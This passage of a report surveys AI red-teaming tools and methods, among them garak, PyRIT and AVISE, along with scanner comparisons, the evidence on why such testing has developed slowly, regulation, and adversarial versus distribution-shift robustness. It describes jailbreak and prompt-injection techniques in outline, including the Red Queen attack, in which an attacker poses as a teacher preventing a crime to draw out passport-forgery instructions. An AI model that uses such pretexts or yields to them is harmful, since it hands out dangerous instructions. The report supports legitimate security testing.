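The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), from IBM Research and the Linux Foundation, has the widest range. It works with text, images, sound, video and tables, and includes attacks for evasion, model extraction and membership inference. Of the five tools for predictive models, only ART supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, popular libraries for building models out of decision trees. If the payments company built its fraud detector with one of these, its testers would probably have to use ART or write their own attacks.

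The other tools are narrower. Foolbox searches for evasive inputs to image and text models, and its users are mostly researchers. TextAttack does the same for models that classify text, such as spam filters. Armory can use ART's attacks, and most of its users work in defence and cybersecurity.

ART is hard to extend. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) points out that learning to write customised attacks takes a long time, and that ART depends on researchers to add the attacks they publish. In 2024 the developers of all four tools were still fixing bugs, but the OWASP AI Exchange advises readers to check for later changes. A tester should check the date of a tool's latest release before relying on it.

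### How a scanner works

For language models, the usual tool is an automated scanner. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four scanners and found that they all had much the same design. A scan involves four parts:

1. The attack generator supplies the prompts. They may come from a fixed collection, or another language model may write them during the test.
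2. The connector sends each prompt to the target and collects the response.
3. The evaluator decides whether the attack succeeded. It may search the response for certain words or patterns, or ask a language model to judge.
4. The report lists the attacks, the responses and the verdicts.

NVIDIA's scanner, garak, calls its attacks "probes", its evaluators "detectors" and its connectors "generators". It also has "buffs", which paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt before garak sends it. By default, garak sends each prompt five times.

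Microsoft's PyRIT can also attack the target over several turns of conversation. An attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and an evaluating model decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. If the attack continues, the attacking model uses the reply to write its next message.

### The main language-model tools in late 2026

Garak and PyRIT have grown considerably since 2024. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0, which has more than 190 probes. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes version 1.2.1, which has a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. PyRIT can also connect to a complete application by operating a web browser.

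Promptfoo is a tool for testing applications during development. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company behind it and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating AI agents. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source, and its team has promised to keep maintaining the free version. One of the best-known tools for testing language models therefore belongs to a company that sells them, though customers who use it to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's can inspect the code.

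Developers stop maintaining some tools. Prompt Fuzzer, another of the ten in the OWASP AI Exchange's review, had gone months without an update by December 2024. Installing several tools together can also be difficult, because they may need conflicting versions of the same software. In January 2026 the data company Databricks released BlackIce, which packages 14 tools, including PyRIT, to run together.

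Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) warned in *garak* that nobody can list every weakness of even one language model, and that automatic detectors of failure are fragile. All of garak's probes were in English at the time. Garak also did not test the system around the model for problems such as poor access controls, so it would not have checked whether the payments company's refund service accepted any amount.

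Derczynski and colleagues also oppose treating garak's results as a benchmark, because the same output can be a serious failure in one application and harmless in another. In their view, an output counts as a failure only once somebody has set a policy for the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly argue that testers need an operational objective before they start.

### Two tests of scanners

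In October 2024, Brokman and colleagues published what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on insecure code, against four language models. They also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the scanners' scoring. Both the scanners and the models have since changed, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a test's outcome could depend on the choice of tool. The success rates below are for jailbreaks of GPT-4o, as scored by each scanner's own evaluator.

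| Scanner | Attack prompts of all kinds | Jailbreak success rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | 55.0% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 330 | 9.0% |
| Giskard | 190 | 7.8% |

A company that used only Giskard might have thought GPT-4o fairly safe, while one that used garak would have been alarmed. The scanners also disagreed about which model was weakest. PyRIT was most successful at jailbreaking Mistral Small, and the other three at jailbreaking Command R.

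Some of the difference came from evaluators' mistakes. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%. It recorded one successful attack as a failure because the model's reply lacked a colon. PyRIT's evaluators, which were language models, made the fewest errors.

Brokman and colleagues recommended garak for teams that test many different applications and want a large collection of ready-made attacks, and PyRIT for teams willing to write their own.

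Lempinen and colleagues released AVISE, a framework for building automated security tests, in April 2026. It has the same basic parts as other scanners, and users can set how many times a test runs. To demonstrate it, they automated an existing attack called Red Queen, in which the attacker claims to want to prevent a crime. For example, an attacker posing as a teacher says that students may be planning to make a fake passport, then tries over several messages to get the model to explain how they would do it.

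Lempinen and colleagues chose 25 of these scripted conversations and tried them on nine open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Nemotron 3 Super 120B. They first ran the test with a small adversarial model that could rewrite each message after the opening one to fit the tested model's last reply. They then repeated it with the scripted messages unchanged. A second copy of the same small model judged the results, and the researchers checked all its verdicts.

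| | Fixed script | Script adapted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the evaluator | 60 of 225 (27%) | 113 of 225 (50%) |
| Successes according to the researchers | 19 of 225 (8%) | 108 of 225 (48%) |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 79% | 92% |

The fixed scripts mostly failed because the target gave an unexpected reply and the next scripted message no longer made sense. A scanner that only replays old conversations can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The evaluator's results also greatly understated the benefit of adapting the script, which less than doubled the success rate by the evaluator's count but raised it almost sixfold by the researchers' count.

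The results for individual models are less certain. With the adapted script, the evaluator's success rates ranged from 8% for Qwen 3.5 35B to 84% for Ministral 3 14B. But each rate comes from only 25 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's 8% runs from 2% to 25%. AVISE recommends at least 100 runs. The test also covers only one kind of deception, and it measures whether a model gives harmful instructions. The payments company would learn very little from it about whether a thief could obtain a refund.

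### Published methods

Testers can use published methods to decide what to protect and when they have tested enough, which scanners don't cover. Several of these methods come from OWASP projects. The OWASP AI Exchange provides the step-by-step procedures for evasion, prompt injection and document retrieval described earlier. It also refers readers to the OWASP AI Testing Guide, first published in November 2025, for more on security testing and document retrieval.

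The GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which OWASP published on 20 October 2026, covers models, applications, agents and systems that accept images or sound. It divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NIST's 2008 guide had four. Most of the additions suit AI systems. Mapping the attack surface deserves its own phase when an agent reads text from many sources, and so does persistence when planted text can stay in an agent's memory. A separate impact assessment makes testers consider whether a strange output would do any harm.

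The OWASP AI Exchange recommends the Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (2025) for testing agents, which it wrote with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The guide gives practical tests for 12 threat categories, including manipulation of an agent's goals, corruption of its memory and collusion between agents.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used equivalent for ordinary networks. ATLAS gives each technique a number, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection and AML.T0054 for jailbreaks, so two teams can tell whether they tried the same thing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains that testers choose techniques from ATLAS and carry them out with PyRIT, which has no catalogue of its own.

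The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to decide in advance how much they must cover, and to report any category of threat they did not test as a finding. A tester who runs a scanner and reports only its results breaks this rule without noticing, because the results don't list the attacks that the scanner doesn't include.

### Which threats do the tools cover?

The OWASP AI Exchange checks each of its ten tools against the same 15 threats. The table below combines the results. Besides the tools already mentioned, it includes DeepSec, which tests image and text models, and Guardrail, which is mainly a defence.

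| Threat | Tools for predictive models | Tools for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | All five | All five |
| Direct prompt injection | Armory | garak, PyRIT, Prompt Fuzzer, Guardrail |
| Indirect prompt injection | None | promptfoo |
| Model poisoning during development | ART, Armory, TextAttack | None |
| Model poisoning after deployment | None | None |
| Poisoning of training data | None | None |
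| Model extraction through queries | ART | None |
| Theft of the model during development | None | None |
| Theft of the deployed model | None | None |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data) or membership inference | ART | None |
| Leak of training data | None | None |
| Disclosure of data | None | None |
| Leak of users' inputs | None | None |
| Denial of service | None | None |
| Output that contains an injection attack | None | None |

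Nine of the 15 threats have no tool, and only evasion and direct prompt injection have tools in both columns. Some of the empty cells matter less than others, because someone who steals a model file or a training set has usually broken into a server or a cloud account, and conventional penetration testers already have tools for that.

Other cells in the table were wrong or are out of date. In June 2024, three months before the assessment, Derczynski and colleagues described garak probes for indirect injection and for making a model repeat its training data. The table also understates what ART covers, since Lempinen and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis on reproducing its data-poisoning attacks. NVIDIA now lists garak modules for data leakage and for attacks on the software that receives a model's output, which would fill at least two of the empty rows.

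The filled cells need the same caution, because they don't show how thorough a tool is. Foolbox and garak both count as covering evasion, although Foolbox makes small numerical changes to an input and garak tries to trick a chatbot with words.

### Are dedicated tools still lacking?

In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues wrote that no single tool was in wide use for auditing language models, and that there was no equivalent of Metasploit, the standard collection of working exploits for ordinary software. That is no longer true. Anyone with a little technical skill can now run garak's probes against a chatbot for free, and good attack libraries for image classifiers have existed for longer. Several kinds of test still have no widely used tool.

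The largest gap is in testing whole systems. Garak and PyRIT can now reach a complete application, but they may be unable to detect what it does. When the Cloud Security Alliance evaluated PyRIT in June 2026, it found that PyRIT scores an agent by its written replies and can't detect which tools the agent uses. If the payments company's dispute assistant issued an invalid refund and then wrote "I'm unable to help with that", PyRIT would count the attack as a failure. The testers would have to connect PyRIT to the refund service's records themselves. PyRIT also doesn't test for network intrusion or ways around a login. The Alliance puts PyRIT's support for core red-teaming tasks at over 95%, but for system-level tests of agents at only 40%.

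Agents that work on long tasks are even harder to test. PyRIT can hold a long conversation, but it has no built-in way to detect gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. It can't track an agent's internal state, and it attacks one target at a time, so it can't test how a compromised agent affects the agents it works with. Garak has begun to cover agents with a module for attacking them.

Some tools cover poisoning of predictive models, but the table shows none for language models. Scanners send prompts to a finished model, whereas a poisoning test needs a copy of the training process. A company that trains its own language model would have to build most of the test itself.

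All five language-model tools in the OWASP AI Exchange's review handled only text, but Garak has since added attacks that use images and audio. In April 2026, Lempinen and colleagues still reported a significant lack of tools for models that combine several kinds of input and for models that keep learning after deployment. They plan to extend AVISE to both, but its first published test is for text.

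Environmental change is missing. All 15 threats in the table involve an attacker, and the OWASP AI Exchange leaves drift to ordinary performance checks. Separate software monitors drift but doesn't attack the system. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that PyRIT makes it hard to see how an agent handles changes in its environment. A scan of the security assistant described earlier would therefore not reveal that a renamed log field makes it dismiss real intrusions. Testers could check for this by giving the assistant the same alerts in the old and new formats and comparing its decisions, but they would first have to think of the renamed field.

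## Why have dedicated methods and products been slow to develop?

Companies noticed the shortage of tools years ago. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about how they protected their models from attack. Nearly 90% lacked the right tools. The figure is 25 of 28 organisations in the introduction and 22 of 25 in the detailed results, which leave out three government bodies that gave no usable answer.

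Only five of the 28 organisations in the sample had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst worried more about phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". If anything, the sample should have been ahead of the rest of industry, because ten of the organisations were cybersecurity organisations and the sample included only organisations whose machine learning was fairly mature.

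Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, which MITRE ATLAS now provides, and for automated tests, which scanners now run. Their interviews therefore help explain why development started late, but we need newer evidence to explain the gaps that remain.

### No agreed definition of a finding

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the same uncertainty in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, for which they interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts for language models. Some interviewees didn't know whether a prompt counted as an attack if it worked on one model but not another, or worked only once. Some responses were also hard to judge, such as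 those that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, or that explained how to build a bomb but with fictional instructions that posed no danger. Two interviewees found it hard to say whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had infringed copyright.

Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study also excluded work on security exploits, so it is mainly about harmful answers. A security tester with a clear operational objective has an easier job, because they can check whether the payments company's dispute assistant issued the invalid refund.

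Developers have released scanners despite the confusion, but it has made the results hard to use. Erez and colleagues found that two evaluators could score the same responses very differently, so a buyer can't treat a scanner's success rate as a reliable measure of the system's security.

### Tests and tools that need constant rebuilding

One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the choice of attack data depends first on what the application is for. The planted-ticket test illustrates this, because its detector needed information about which customer had written the ticket and which accounts belonged to other people, and no supplier could have built that into a product in advance.

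Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found similar problems in interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Of the 15 people interviewed after two pilot interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One interviewee tested a government chatbot against an official list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, which a general-purpose scanner from another country would probably not include.

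This explanation also fits the gaps in the tools. Scanners are most developed for attacks that can be tried on many targets, such as jailbreaks of chatbots or small changes to photographs. They are weakest at testing whole agents, whose tools and permissions differ between companies.

The tools also need rebuilding, because the software they depend on keeps changing. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) found 28 open-source tools for testing how models cope with attacks or other changes to their inputs. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive (nobody had changed the main version of the code for 180 days), and the owner of the remaining tool had archived it. The paper estimated that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years, and that only 30% are still active after five. CleverHans,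 one of the inactive tools, has more than 6,400 stars on GitHub.

Part of the problem is that people built tools, the first of them in 2016, and then stopped maintaining them. Most of the 28 tools came from universities, and earlier research suggests that academic projects often become inactive once the paper is published or the grant ends. An inactive tool may still work, though, and some projects may be finished.

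### Too few people with both skills

A tester of AI systems needs to understand both security and machine learning. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports 15 interviews at European start-ups, in which most participants didn't understand the subject well enough to secure their models. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference.

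The contrast is weaker than it sounds because 10 of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. One of the machine-learning results also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056, against a limit of 0.05).

Some of the shortage comes from how organisations choose to staff the work. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had been testing for less than a year. In one organisation, the whole test team was four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Having more experts available might not have changed this, because the organisations apparently didn't think the job needed senior people.

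Training has become easier to find. In June 2026 the training company OffSec announced a certification for AI red teamers (*Introducing OSAI*, 2026), with a 24-hour practical exam in which candidates attack AI systems. According to the course page (*AI-300*), the material takes 50 to 100 hours and prices start at $1,749. If an experienced penetration tester can learn the essentials in that time, the shortage should ease fairly quickly. But the time estimate comes from OffSec, which sells the course, and it is too early to know whether people with the certificate find more flaws.

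### Limited access and legal risk

Outside testers often can't see much of the system. Brundage and colleagues reviewed how third parties assessed the most advanced AI systems as of December 2025, and found that most could only send inputs and read outputs. They worked under confidential contracts and depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

Such testers can't run gradient attacks or poisoning tests, and neither can a company that rents a language model. In 2020, ten of the 28 organisations relied on machine-learning services from a cloud provider, and one expected its provider to handle security. Limited access is therefore a good explanation for the lack of poisoning tests for language models. It doesn't explain why so few tools test agents as whole systems, because the payments company has full access to its own refund service and can send it any request.

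Legal risk mainly affects people who test without an invitation. An AI company's terms of service may forbid attempts to make its model misbehave, so a researcher who tries could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Authorised testers can have this problem too. The payments company can permit attacks on its own assistant, but the language model inside belongs to a supplier with its own terms. Auditors also worry that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price.

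Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they act in good faith, follow agreed rules and disclose flaws responsibly. In January 2026 this was still a proposal, though the researchers point out that developers could promise much of this protection in their own contracts without waiting for legislation. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

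Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how many tests legal fears have prevented. Outsiders submit many reports when owners invite them. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* cites figures from HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find flaws. In 2025, valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% and valid reports of AI flaws in general by 210%. This suggests that permission to test matters, but the number of AI products also grew, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

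### Flaws that nobody can patch or score

Suppliers of ordinary software can usually fix a flaw and send customers a patch. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it learned abusive language from Twitter users. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that taking a model offline may be impossible if it is already running on customers' devices. They also didn't know how a developer could confirm that a repaired model no longer had the weakness and still worked as well as before.

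A company may prefer not to pay for a test if it expects the test to find flaws it cannot fix. One tester told Ren and colleagues about a test in which the team managed to pause the sensors of a weather-prediction system. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and managers ordered the testers to stop.

For agents, though, the best fix is often a change outside the model. Any competent programmer could have made the changes that fixed the payments company's support agent. Fraud detectors and image classifiers are harder to fix, because hardening the model usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

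The severity of flaws in AI models is also hard to score. Flaws in ordinary software usually get an identifier in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score from 0 to 10, which helps companies decide what to fix first. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted the same for models but didn't know how to calculate the score. The conventional method rates the complexity of an attack only as low or high, which is little help in describing an attack with a 6% chance of working on each attempt. The harm from an attack also depends on what each product allows the model to do.

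The old system can still handle a flaw in a particular product. Microsoft registered EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract confidential data through Copilot, as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it 9.3. OWASP is also developing a way to adjust the conventional score for agents, based on features such as autonomy and access to tools. But weaknesses shared by many models, such as following instructions in text from untrusted sources, still don't fit easily into a list of separate flaws.

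### Buyers who cannot judge a test

A client who can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one has little reason to pay more for the thorough one. Careful testers then lose business to cheaper rivals, and nobody gains much by investing in better methods. Brokman and colleagues' comparison of scanners shows how difficult it is to judge a test's quality, since the scanners' results for the same model differed widely.

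In August 2026, CREST, a non-profit that accredits security companies, launched an accreditation for firms that test systems built on generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). CREST assesses a firm's staff, methods, tools, quality controls and evidence. The tests must cover the whole system, including its data sources, memory and tools. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

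Buyers need to check which accreditation a firm has. CREST (2026) has begun to assess how security companies use AI in their own work, but that assessment does not show whether they can test a client's AI.

IoT Insider reports CREST's view that buyers had few ways to tell real specialists from firms that only claimed expertise. CREST and its members gain from saying so, but the disagreement between scanners suggests they are right. The accreditation shows that a firm works in an orderly way but doesn't measure how many flaws it finds. To find out, a buyer could put a few known weaknesses in a copy of the system and see whether the testers report them.

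Large vendors have been buying companies that make testing tools. Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, Zscaler acquired SPLX that November, and OpenAI announced its deal for Promptfoo four months later. These deals suggest that the products now have a market, but they also create conflicts of interest. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler sell defences, so they benefit when a test finds problems that their other products can fix. OpenAI benefits when its models look safe.

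Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing as a warning, because auditors that relied on a few large clients for most of their income missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. An owner has even more influence than a large client, but that doesn't prove that any of these tools has become biased. A worried customer can repeat the test with a tool from an unconnected supplier.

### Did companies want to know?

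Some evidence suggests that demand for better tests was weak, whereas the explanations above all assume that companies wanted them and couldn't get them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who work with machine learning, found that attacks on models were less common than other security incidents. A company with a limited budget could reasonably have spent it on passwords and malware first. However, the interviews at European start-ups had already found some real attacks on machine-learning systems, in the form of semi-automated fraud.

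Ren and colleagues found resistance even inside companies that ran tests. Eleven interviewees described tests that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release, when any serious finding would require expensive changes and delay the release. One tester's manager hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

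These accounts come from a small group of people in China, most of whom tested for harmful content rather than break-ins. But the incentives they describe aren't unique to China, and help explain why better tools alone might not lead to better tests.

### Does the law create demand?

The European Union's AI Act applies its main testing duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this purpose. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance, including through poisoning and evasion. Withstanding planted text would therefore not be enough if a renamed data field could make the system fail.

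Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This covers gradual changes that no test before release could have revealed.

Neither duty applies yet. NVISO gives August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

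Unfinished standards were a large part of the reason. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of security but doesn't define it. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details, but they missed their 2025 deadline. AI CERTs reports that a third body, ETSI, published a European standard for securing AI models and systems in January 2026, but that standard isn't one the Commission ordered for the Act. Until the ordered standards are ready, a test supplier can't promise that its product will show compliance.

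Even when the duties apply, they will create less work for outside testers than one might expect, since most providers of systems classed as high-risk because of their use may assess their own compliance. The Act also leaves out many systems that attackers would like to fool. It treats AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but explicitly excepts AI used to detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would not cover the payments company's fraud detector.

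American rules focus on the largest developers. California already requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require companies to have safety policies but rarely set detailed standards for what those policies must achieve. A developer can comply with such rules without hiring a penetration tester.

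Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July, that will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House reached a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in September 2026. Under its timetable, the six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check.

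An audit does not have to include an attack on the system, but Brundage and colleagues think adversarial testing should be a core part of audits that deal with security and misuse. If auditors agree, these rules will create steady demand for testers, but only at a handful of very large companies. A business that connects one of those companies' models to its own customer records will still have to decide whether to pay for a test.

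### Which explanations does the evidence support best?

None of these studies measures what slowed the field down. Interviews show what practitioners find difficult, but not whether the field would have developed faster without those difficulties.

The best-supported explanation is that much of the work is specific to each system. Practitioners say this in separate studies, and it correctly predicts which tests have good tools. Weak demand is the next best-supported explanation. In 2020 few organisations were ready to assign staff to the work, and five years later Ren and colleagues found small, inexperienced teams that started late and whose managers didn't always want to hear the results. Buyers also couldn't judge the quality of a test, which probably weakened demand further because they couldn't see what a better one would give them.

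Skilled people were in short supply in 2020, but the newer evidence comes from small samples, and low demand may have caused part of the shortage. Limited access explains a few gaps, especially in tests for poisoning. The lack of patches matters more for predictive models than for agents, and the lack of an agreed definition has done more to make results hard to compare than to keep products off the market. The evidence that legal risk slowed development is the weakest, because nobody has counted the tests it prevented.

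## Does a system that resists attack also resist ordinary change?

Most of the evidence suggests that resisting attack does not make a system resist ordinary change, because the two tests measure different errors. The payments company's fraud detector could withstand a determined thief and still fail to cope with a new payment method.

### The worst error and the average error

Let f be the model, x an input and y its right answer. The expression 1[f(x) ≠ y] equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. An evasion test estimates

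worst-case error = average over P of max 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each input from the ordinary distribution P, the attacker chooses the most damaging change δ within the limit ε. A test of ordinary change estimates

average-case error = average over Q of 1[f(x) ≠ y]

Here Q is the distribution of inputs after nature, users or suppliers have changed something. Nobody picks these inputs to make the model fail.

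Suppose each fraudulent payment has ten possible versions, with different amounts and times. A thief can submit any of them, and ordinary changes in fraud produce each one equally often. Detector A misses one of the ten versions of every fraud. Detector B misses all ten versions of 20 frauds in every 100 and catches every version of the other 80.

| | Average-case error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
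| Detector A | 10% | 100% |
| Detector B | 20% | 20% |

Detector A handles ordinary change better, but a thief who looks for its weakness will always find it. Detector B makes twice as many mistakes as Detector A on average but is much harder to attack.

When both tests cover the same set of changes, the average error can't be higher than the worst-case error, so B's average error is at most 20%. An attack test could therefore be evidence about ordinary change, but only under two conditions that rarely hold. First, the ordinary changes would have to be within the attacker's limits, and a new payment method probably wouldn't be among the ten versions. Second, the testers would have to find the true worst case, and a search that finds nothing worse doesn't prove that nothing worse exists.

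Similarly, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that engineers generally can't assume that a self-driving car that passes the most critical test will pass easier ones, because its autopilot may not behave rationally enough. Engineers often make this assumption when they test hardware.

### Random noise and nearby errors

The best theoretical argument for a link comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied image classifiers and asked how far an image is from the nearest one that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the error rate under random noise gives the exact answer:

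d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance to the nearest error, σ is the strength of the noise in each pixel value, and μ is the error rate under that noise. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so noise of strength 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and noise of that strength typically moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. The attacker needs less than a twentieth of that distance because random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier example of a linear detector.

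Ford and colleagues searched neural networks for errors with projected gradient descent and mostly found them at about the distances the formula predicts, even though the networks aren't linear. They also applied a theorem that holds for any model. If a model gets a share μ of an image's noisy versions wrong, at least half of those versions lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A model that makes mistakes under noise must therefore be vulnerable to small attacks on noisy images.

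The argument is much weaker in the other direction, from resisting ordinary change to resisting attack. If the linear model's error rate under noise falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.31, which would make an attack just slightly harder.

The experiments also showed that the link between resisting attack and resisting ordinary change depends on the kind of change. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 model more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones. In the most severe contrast test, the adversarially trained model classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. Another model, trained on noisy images, classified 57% of very noisy images correctly but only 10% of compressed copies of such images, although a person could hardly see the difference.

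### From artificial changes to natural ones

Noise and simulated fog are artificial changes that researchers make to existing pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether resistance to such changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs, using 204 models and 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on any test, so the paper measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on changed data beyond what its accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

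One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none, so the attack results were of almost no use in predicting how a model would handle the new photographs.

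Taori and colleagues did find exceptions. In one test, models classified neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to a person, and were scored on their worst frame. Hardened models beat their expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because the difference between two such frames resembles the small changes that adversarial training prepares a model for. But hardening had also lowered the models' accuracy in general, so hardened versions of ResNet-50, a common architecture, were still 8.5 points less accurate than unhardened versions on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

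Hardening raised one model's accuracy on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects by 5.7 points. The hardened model's accuracy on these images was also 22.7 points higher than expected.

### Does this still hold for newer models?

Both studies tested models from 2020 or earlier, but newer work on images mostly agrees with them. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 image models through fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a general model to a particular task. On one set of photographs, accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The team also tested robustness to changed data by training models on one style of image, such as clip art, and testing them on others. By contrast, accuracy on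 the unfamiliar styles rose, levelled off and stayed close to the trend in ordinary accuracy.

A fine-tuning method could also help with one problem and not the other. Updating every parameter gave the best results on unfamiliar styles, at about 73%, but a below-average balance between accuracy and attack resistance on all five datasets used for the attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the two kinds of robustness separately. However, they measured the two kinds on different datasets, and none of their models had been hardened.

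*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that link images with text. They included several versions of CLIP, a model that can classify pictures from a written description of each class, and some of these versions had been hardened against attack. The hardened versions did about as well as ordinary CLIP on standard ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified but difficult photographs, they scored 34.2%, which was worse than ordinary CLIP. People classify about 90% of these photographs correctly. ImageNet-A isn't a fair sample of ordinary change, though, because its creators kept only photographs that an older model had misclassified.

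Hardened CLIP was also worse at recognising objects with a misleading written label stuck on them, a different kind of attack. Resistance can fail to carry over even between more similar attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, first against attacks that capped the change to each pixel value, then against attacks limited by other measures of the size of a change. Taking the worst result for each model lowered its measured robustness by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

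Some recent results, however, suggest that training against attacks can also help a model handle ordinary change. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for models that identify birds from recordings. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studied models whose training data contains a misleading cue, such as a background that usually goes with one class. It describes a trade-off between resisting attack and resisting ordinary change as the usual pattern, but finds specific conditions in which adversarial perturbations help with both. An owner can't assume in advance that hardening a system against attack will help or harm its handling of ordinary change.

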